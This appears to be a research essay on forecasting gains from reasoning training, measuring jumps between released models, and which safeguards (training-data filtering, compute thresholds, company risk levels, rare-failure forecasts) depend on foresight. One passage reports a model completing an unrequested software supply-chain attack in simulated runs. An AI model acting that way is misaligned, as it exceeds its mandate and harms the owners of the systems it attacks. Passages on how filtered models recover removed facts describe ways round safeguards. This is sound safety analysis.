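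That can't be the whole explanation, because in mathematics Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models and still found that the original models did better at large k. Thirty-two attempts may be too few. In the invented example, the trained model is still ahead at 32 attempts but well behind at 256. Differences in the models and the difficulty of the problems could also matter. The most plausible reading is that much of the gain so far comes from making rare successes common, and that training sometimes extends the range of problems a model can solve, especially on tasks where success was very rare before training.

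### Sampling the pretrained model for a warning

The dispute matters to a forecaster because if a model already succeeds occasionally, a developer can find this out before reasoning training starts. In the invented example, a developer who allows one attempt per problem sees a score of 2% and has little reason to expect 48%. With 256 attempts per problem, the developer sees the model solve almost every problem at least once. But if the chance of success on each attempt were one in ten million, all 256 attempts would almost certainly fail, and any later success would be a surprise.

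Even when sampling works, it overpredicts. In the example, it would flag all 100 problems, but training would make the model reliable on only 60. So pass@k identifies abilities that training might bring out, but the forecaster still needs to estimate how many it will.

Correct answers can also be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the successful attempts to check the reasoning. Outsiders also need access to the pretrained model, which companies usually don't release for their strongest systems.

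Sampling a model also doesn't reveal abilities it will learn from another model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its original version at every k they tested. For small models with stronger teachers, such as VibeThinker-3B, the teacher's abilities may predict what training will add better than the student's rare successes do.

### Predicting the gain before training

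Several studies from 2026 tried to predict the result of reasoning training from measurements of the pretrained model. Shen and colleagues used chess because they could afford to repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models with between 5 million and a billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of working through possible moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The results fit a simple law:

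score = f(pretraining loss) + g · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, C₀ is a fixed reference amount, and f is a curve fitted to the data. The gain from each tenfold increase in computation is g, which was larger for models pretrained on more games. Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning. The absolute value of the rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the reference amount. The correlation was weaker before reinforcement learning.

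These models differed widely in size and training, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The law also covers only the part of the curve before scores level off. Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 14 saved copies of a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, but those all came from one pretraining run. Like the link that Du and colleagues found, this one may not hold if the pretraining text changes.

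In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining increased the later gain from reinforcement learning on competition-style problems far more than making the model four times as large did. They also found that models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards, so measuring it beforehand could be a low-compute way to tell whether reinforcement learning will work at all.

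The original model's pass rate is much less useful for predicting which problems will improve. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared 18 training runs, most of them by other groups, on two models with 1.5 billion parameters. The main analysis covered competition problems that the original model had solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its sampled attempts. Largely the same problems improved in separate runs on the same model. From that consistency, Duan estimates that a perfect forecast could have a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain, but the original pass rate had a correlation of only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other.

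The best predictor was another team's earlier run on the same model. Its gains correlated with a new run's gains at 0.52 for one model and 0.34 for the other. For the best measurement of the original model, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.17. The two models' gains correlated with each other at only 0.25. This suggests that the first reasoning version of a new pretrained model will be the hardest to forecast problem by problem, and later versions somewhat easier. Duan's method leaves out problems the original model never solved, which are the most likely to produce surprises.

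For those problems, a forecaster could test the component skills separately. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring whether a model can do each step of a solution individually and whether it ever produces the whole solution. If it can do both, reinforcement learning should make success more common. If it can do the steps but hardly ever combines them, training may teach it to do so or may not help. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

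Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some models could do every step reliably but didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. After a modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the steps, they began to produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then helped substantially. Someone who predicted improvement from tests of the individual steps alone would have been wrong if the developer used only reinforcement learning, but right if the developer added the worked examples first. Forecasters need to state which training stages they are assuming for problems like these.

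### Thinking time after release

A model's score can also rise without further training if it spends longer on each problem. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two plots of accuracy on AIME problems. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used for reinforcement learning in one, and of the computation used to think about each problem in the other. OpenAI left the amounts of computation off the plots, so outsiders could see the trend but couldn't calculate a forecast from it.

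Suppose a model scores 40% with 2,000 tokens of thinking per problem and gains 15 points from each tenfold increase. It would score 55% with 20,000 tokens and 70% with 200,000. The gains must eventually stop, since no score can pass 100%, and they may stop well before that. A developer who tested the model only at 2,000 tokens would underestimate what it could do for a customer willing to pay for 200,000. Forecasts for reasoning models therefore need to include a thinking budget as well as a date.

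Thinking time and training also affect each other. Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling with longer attempts. This suggests that if developers train their next model to use extra tokens, it may gain more from the same number than tests on an existing model would indicate.

Users can also use the extra computation to make many separate attempts. The gain depends on whether they can recognise a right answer. If a program can check each attempt, they can keep one that works, and their success rate is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Some dangerous tasks have a built-in check. For example, someone trying to break into a server finds out whether each attempt worked. For these tasks, pass@k measures what a patient user can already do with the model.

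When users have no way to check answers, they can make several attempts and take the most common answer. This works very well if the right answer comes up 30% of the time and every wrong one less than 5%. If the right answer comes up 20% of the time and one wrong answer 30%, more attempts make the result worse. An average score from single attempts doesn't show which case applies, so the forecaster also needs to look at how the wrong answers are distributed.

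### Fields without checkable answers

Gains are hardest to predict in subjects that weren't used in training. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding code to the Qwen model's training improved its results on coding, but not on every other kind of task. They suggest that training makes a model favour certain strategies, which help on a new task only if they suit it. Reinforcement learning left the scores of Bansal and colleagues' much smaller model essentially unchanged on six general benchmarks. For a field outside the training, a sensible starting forecast is therefore little change on average, with a wide range in both directions.

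Even these tests had answers that could be scored. None of the studies above measured whether reasoning training improves legal argument, business strategy or persuasion, where no program can reliably mark an answer. Most of the methods above rely on automatic marking. Without it, forecasters can't easily fit a curve to thousands of attempts or look for rare successes in the pretrained model. People would have to read about 60 answers to every question to have a 95% chance of seeing an ability that shows up in 5% of attempts.

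## Measuring the size of jumps between released models

Outsiders can't sample a pretrained model or follow its training, but they can see how released models score. A forecaster can rely more on the earlier trend if past releases have mostly stayed near it than if they have often been years ahead of it. Checking which is true requires a way to measure the size of a jump.

### Years of progress at the earlier rate

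AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a formula for the size of a jump in years:

jump = (new score − last score) / earlier yearly gain − years since the last score

In its example, a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Without subtracting the elapsed time, a trend that stalled for a century and then caught up would look like a huge jump.

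AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is worth at least 10 years of progress and large if it is worth at least 100. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. That judgement is subjective but necessary, because when the earlier points scatter widely, almost any new point will fall off the trend line.

The method comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covered 38 trends in past technologies, from bridge spans to book production. Twenty trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had at least one large one. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers counted 88 substantial jumps, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. They deliberately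 picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these numbers are a loose upper bound for technology in general.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition competition that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, but the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet's.

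Jumps were much more common in measures of a single feature than in measures of how well a product does its job. Thirteen of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of the largest ship, had a substantial jump. Only two of six trends in product performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day, had one, and none had a large one. The samples are small, but they suggest that scores on a narrow AI test will jump more often than a broad index.

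The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens even faster.

### The first reasoning models on Epoch's index

The broadest public measure of progress in language models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from nearly 40 benchmarks. An index like this estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index made only from mathematics questions:

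chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With a = 1, a model one unit better has a 73% chance. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. These are its score and three earlier records, from Epoch AI's table of models.

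| Model | Release | Score | Error margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.9 | 124.5–131.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 127.3–137.5 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.9 | 132.4–141.8 |

o1-preview beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5.85 points after 84 days, or 0.23 years. The size of the jump depends on when the earlier trend begins.

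| | Trend from March 2023 | Trend from February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain up to June 2024 | 4.2 points in 1.27 years | 3.1 points in 0.31 years |
| Earlier rate | 3.3 points a year | 10.2 points a year |
| Value of 5.85 points at that rate | 1.78 years | 0.57 years |
| Jump after subtracting 0.23 years | about 1.55 years | about 0.34 years (four months) |

In one column o1-preview is a year and a half ahead of schedule, and in the other it is four months ahead, because the two columns compare it with different trends. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, and a trend that includes that year is much flatter, which makes o1-preview look further ahead.

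AI Impacts' rule for choosing a baseline favours the shorter trend. Its researchers start a new trend once progress has been unusually fast at two points in a row, and the index had reached three new highs in quick succession between February and June 2024. But the shorter trend is based on a gain of 3.1 points, smaller than the margin of error on any of the scores. Neither trend is clear enough to make the jump robust.

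The error margins affect the result as much as the baseline does. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores in a later edition of the index, which changes the two results to about 1.7 years and 3.3 months. That edition gives GPT-4 a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score was 120.8, the longer trend was steeper and the jump shrinks to about seven months, but if it was 129, the jump grows to seven years. At the top of the range, the record didn't rise between GPT-4 and o1-preview, so there is no earlier rate to divide by.

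The measured size of the jump also depends on which model is chosen to mark the arrival of reasoning. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, 12.7 points above the record Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set six months earlier. This puts o1 3.4 years ahead of the longer trend or nine months ahead of the shorter one.

By any of these calculations, the jump is well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To reach it on the longer trend, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 164, more than Claude Fable 5 achieved 21 months later. A ten-year threshold suits ships and bridges better than a field in which companies release new models every few months. The survey wouldn't have counted an 18-month jump, but a jump of that size would cause serious trouble for a developer who had expected to have those 18 months to prepare a protection.

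Forecasters have to choose a baseline, but they can do so before the next model comes out. It also helps to report the result for a second reasonable baseline. If the two results differ by a factor of four, as they do here, the measured size of the jump depends mostly on the choice of baseline.

A more basic objection is that equal steps on the index may not be equal gains in ability. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Converting points to years doesn't solve this, because the earlier gain and the new one come from different parts of the scale.

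### A faster trend since 2024

Progress since then looks more like an acceleration than a single jump. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch later estimated that reasoning models have improved almost linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

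Epoch dates the start of the faster pace to April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. The models that raised the record that spring, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, weren't reasoning models. If Epoch's date is about right, reasoning models sustained the faster pace but can't have started it.

In its April 2026 report on acceleration, Epoch tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, and repeated this as more data came in. For three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data can't show whether the pace changed once or kept accelerating.

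Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at this kind of task, although WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming.

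*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, above even the faster trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June. At 14 points a year, that 11.5-point gain would take about ten months, but it took five, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead. This estimate is rough because Epoch re-estimates old scores and has also changed its statistical method, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

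### Time horizons and their ceiling

The research nonprofit METR measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is always much shorter. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, most of the tasks involve software because it is easy to check whether a program works.

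Horizons grow exponentially, so the earlier rate is measured as a doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates it at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That increase is 1.17 doublings, which put Opus 4.6 about one month ahead of the faster trend or five months ahead of the slower one. The increase and both leads may be somewhat larger, because the 320-minute figure predates a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

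METR can no longer measure jumps at the frontier this way. It lists Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that could do a month of work would score about the same as one that could do three days of work. The January update increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within months these were not enough to measure frontier models reliably.

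### Cyber tasks and puzzles

Narrower tests show bigger departures from trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks how well advanced AI models carry out cyberattacks on their own. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported results above the earlier trend.

A later result from the institute is striking, but the jump is harder to measure. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model completed an unrequested attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Impacts calculates a jump only when there are at least two earlier data points, and this result has one. The figures also combine a model's ability to carry out such an attack with its tendency to attempt one unasked.

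ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score when the test launched in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the Provider Adapter harness includes features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context.

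Between March and July, the best score rose by about 7.4 percentage points a month. The table shows how far ahead of that pace GPT-6 Astra was, and how far ahead it was when the pace is calculated in log-odds.

| GPT-6 Astra's score | Jump in percentage points | Jump in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 62.7% (Standard) | about 3 months | none |
| 99.9% (Provider Adapter) | about 8 months | about 5½ months |

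The model was therefore anywhere from exactly on schedule to eight months ahead. The foundation treats the Standard result as the one to compare with other models, which is sensible because a jump calculated from the other result reflects both a better model and better software around it. But the higher score is the better measure of what GPT-6 Astra could do that day. Neither trend is reliable with only two earlier points.

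GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 on the Epoch index was only about a month ahead of the 14-point trend. This fits AI Impacts' finding that jumps are more common in narrow measures. A steady index is therefore only limited reassurance for a forecaster worried about one dangerous ability.

### The dispute over acceleration

The strongest claim that progress is speeding up again comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't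 cause the speedup. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

This estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but called the amount hard to pin down (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

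The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that the acceleration is real and that METR should have expected it. He concedes that the public models alone could support a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. If he is right, release dates are a poor guide to when abilities arrive, and what looks like a jump to outsiders may have been several smaller steps inside the company.

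A total's growth can also accelerate when the growth of its parts does not. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. The record score on a capability index could similarly start rising faster if a company that improves faster takes the lead.

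Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These results are a useful check on the benchmarks because real research is less like the problems developers train for. However, they come from one company and predate METR's report on another.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that it is either. Marcus could be right whatever the size of the jump, because a model can be years ahead of a trend and still fall short of general intelligence.

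### Separating reasoning from scale, tools and spending

Most of these trends can't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning. Epoch points out that within a few months in 2024, developers started using more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long chains of thought, and companies started using more computation on each answer.

Pairs of closely related models are better evidence. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as its chatbot V3, and Epoch estimates that R1 took only about 6% more training computation. R1 scored 139.7 on the index, and V3 scored 133.1. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same day. The version that reasons at length before answering scored 144.8, the version that answers directly scored 139.0, and their 90% intervals don't overlap.

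Both gains are about 6 points, close to o1-preview's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning training and longer thinking could therefore account for most of that jump without a larger model, but we can't tell from these pairs how much each contributed. Other improvements can also help an ordinary chatbot catch up. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 137.1, which closed more than half of V3's gap to R1.

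GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 18 times as much computation to train it as it used for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, below the 141.5 that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, had scored a month earlier.

The effects of tools and spending are harder to separate. The two ARC-AGI-3 results came from the same model on the same day but differ by 37 points, so changes in the surrounding software can raise scores more than a new release does. Part of the rise since 2024 also comes from the one-time catch-up in spending on reasoning training described earlier.

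Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has released a history of its pretrained models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. This could help separate the effects of different stages of training. If perplexity stays on its old trend while index scores rise faster than before, most of the extra gain must come from what happens after pretraining.

Even that wouldn't show whether a large gap between reasoning and recall makes jumps bigger, because the index combines both kinds of test in one number. Researchers could start with the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs and score each model separately on reasoning and recall. With enough pairs from successive years, they could calculate the jumps on each kind of test and see whether the models with the largest gaps were also furthest ahead of the trend.

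## Which safeguards depend on a model's knowledge or on foresight

A model that arrives five months ahead of the trend is a serious problem for a safeguard that takes six months to build. It poses no special problem for a limit on how many requests a customer can send, because that limit works the same way whatever the model can do. Safeguards that keep certain facts from a model may fail if it can derive those facts or get them from somewhere else.

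### Leaving dangerous facts out of training

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training text before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with sensitive topics in biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full text and some on a filtered version. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a technical word list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last part of training, a more selective version passed such documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

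O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while guessing among the four options should score 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the models rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't reduce the models' general knowledge.

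Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. In earlier work, several hundred steps were enough to undo other safeguards, but the filtered models resisted learning the missing material for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of biology text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much training in absolute terms. They expect collecting good text to be a bigger obstacle than the computation.

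Filtering removed the models' recall but did not stop them from using information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 new biology questions, each based on a paper's abstract, and put the questions to the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

A small model that reasons better than it recalls facts may fail a test of dangerous knowledge because it is small, then answer the same questions once it has a search tool. Its score without tools is therefore poor evidence that it is safe to connect to the internet. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the relevant passages without the model's help. This is reassuring about a model that only looks things up, but less so about a strong reasoner, which can also combine the passages in ways the person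 may not be able to.

Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had a loss on medical text as high as that of an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the factor was only about 30. The change in loss is smaller than these factors suggest. With α at 0.05 in the scaling law given earlier, cutting computation by a factor of 7,000 raises the part of the loss above the minimum by about 56%.

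But the filtered models also scored at about chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop in biology. Knowing biology evidently didn't let a model of that size work out medicine. However, neither Rathi and Radford's models nor O'Brien and colleagues' had reasoning training.

### Working out what the filter removed

A model can learn something in training that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and five places identified only by labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place. Without writing out any reasoning, the model then did consistently better than a baseline on questions such as which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt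 instead of training on them, the model did worse, again without written reasoning. This suggests the model had made the inference during training.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both, so the ability may grow as models improve. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites related findings, including models that could describe a behaviour after training only on examples of it. However, Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models and complex patterns.

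Identifying City 50337 is also much easier than recovering information that a filter has removed. The model was trained on about 5,000 statements about each hidden place, in a short period of training on nothing else. It had already learned about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. After good filtering, the hints would be rare and scattered through an enormous amount of text, and the information they pointed to would be missing from the training data. Whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from text that has passed a filter is still an open question, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

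A strong reasoner might also derive a missing fact while answering. Suppose a harmful task requires ten facts and the filter has removed two of them. If the model can derive each missing fact 10% of the time, independently, it derives both 1% of the time. Better reasoning that raises the 10% to 50% would raise the 1% to 25%. If the filter had removed six of the ten facts, the same improvement would raise the model's chance of deriving all six from one in a million to about 1.6%. So better reasoning weakens any filter whose missing facts can be derived, but a filter that removes a wide area around the dangerous facts remains much more effective than a narrow one.

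Data filtering may not be able to prevent some abilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness. General methods seem closer to the tendencies, because models can learn them from text on almost any technical subject. A developer could remove every description of known software flaws from the training data and still end up with a model that finds new ones, since finding them depends mostly on understanding code. Data filtering is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks.

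### Rules based on training computation

Some laws use training computation to decide which models need closer attention. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold relies on ability following training computation closely enough for one number to identify the strongest models. The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Slaughter and May.

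Reasoning training counts towards the total, because the Act adds up all the computation used for training. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a set of language models, shows how a developer does the sum. For each stage, it multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that peak the chips achieved:

224 × 494,208 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.56 ≈ 1.4 × 10²³

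That is the larger of two reinforcement-learning stages. Together, the two stages took about 2.0 × 10²³ operations, including those used to grade the model's answers, compared with 2.5 × 10²³ for the pretraining stage in the same accounts.

Reasoning training can also add a lot of ability with very little computation. DeepSeek's R1 used about 6% more computation than V3, and its gain on the Epoch index was equal to nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate. A model that had used 9 × 10²⁴ operations before a similar stage would finish at about 9.5 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold.

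Training a small model takes far less computation than the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At 6 operations per parameter per token, a model the size of VibeThinker-3B would need about 560 trillion tokens of training text to reach that threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would use 3.6 × 10²³ operations, which is about 1/28 of the threshold but above the 10²³ that the guidelines suggest for counting as a general-purpose model.

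The total could be higher if the small model was distilled from a larger one, meaning that it learned to imitate the larger model's outputs. Regulators also count the larger model's computation when they decide whether a distilled model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the same held for the 10²⁵ presumption, a small model distilled from a flagship model could cross the threshold immediately.

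Thinking time after release doesn't count towards these thresholds. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU rule, a since-revoked American order and an emerging British code, and found that none addresses the computation a model uses to answer questions. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a hypothetical example in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computation on each answer, though few users could afford that. Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long thinking. The three-billion-parameter model above would still fall below that threshold.

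The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the standard as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that matches them in mathematics and code but knows far fewer facts is hard to classify under this standard, and somebody would have to test it before the Commission could decide. Ansari seems right that training thresholds are a useful first screen but not enough alone. They catch the largest models, which include most of the strongest ones, and are most likely to miss a small model with excellent reasoning.

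### Company thresholds and time to prepare

OpenAI's safety rules set levels of dangerous ability and the protections for each level. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so for any model, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the next level, Critical, for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

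OpenAI went from High to Critical in seven months, and from its public warning to the first release in less than four weeks. The dates alone don't show whether the company was surprised, because that depends on what it expected in February. They are also weak evidence about the gap between reasoning and recall. In early September, Astra had the highest index on AA-Omniscience, a recall test, so it isn't a clear example of a strong reasoner with a poor memory.

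A company can allow for jumps when it decides how early to start preparing:

warning level = limit − yearly gain × (preparation time + largest plausible jump)

Suppose a company measures a dangerous ability on a scale that rises by 14 points a year, and the protections take six months to build. To allow also for a sudden jump equal to five months of progress, about the size of Claude Fable 5.2's lead on the Epoch index, it should start building them when a model is 12.8 points below the limit. If it allowed only for the building time, it would start at 7 points below, and a five-month jump would leave it one month to finish. A company that tests its models only every four months should allow for those four months as well.

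A large gap between reasoning and recall also affects which scale the company should use. On a general index, weak scores on factual tests could keep the total low even after the model's coding has become dangerous. For dangers that depend mainly on knowledge, strong mathematics scores could raise the total enough to trigger safeguards too early. The company can avoid both mistakes by testing for each danger directly, with the tools and thinking time that a determined user would have.

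Companies can also apply protections before they have proof that a model needs them. O'Brien and colleagues mention two examples from 2025. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons capable of mass harm. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. This approach makes an exact forecast less important, but it restricts some models that may have been harmless. It also works only if the protections already exist, so companies still have to foresee the need for them.

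### Forecasting rare failures from ordinary tests

Users send a deployed model far more prompts than any test does, so its worst failures may never appear in testing. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompt. Ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred of them.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate the worst case from ordinary tests. For each test prompt, a developer measures the probability p of a harmful response, however small, and converts it to a score:

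ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The highest scores often form a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity, so the developer can extend the line to prompts too rare for the test. Suppose one prompt in 10 scores at least −2.6, one in 100 at least −2.3, and one in 1,000 at least −2.0. A score of −2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.3 to the score, so the worst prompt in a million should score about −1.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%.

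This forecast fails if users send a kind of prompt that the test didn't include. If one prompt in 100,000 is of a kind that causes harm half the time, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one, while a million prompts from users would include about ten. The worst prompts would then have a 50% chance of causing harm, ten times the forecast.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on eleven open models, using real prompts that a dataset's moderation labels marked as toxic. It measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. The table gives the typical size of each model's error at the number of user prompts where its forecast was worst.

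| Qwen3 model | Forecast too low by a factor of | Gemma 3 model | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
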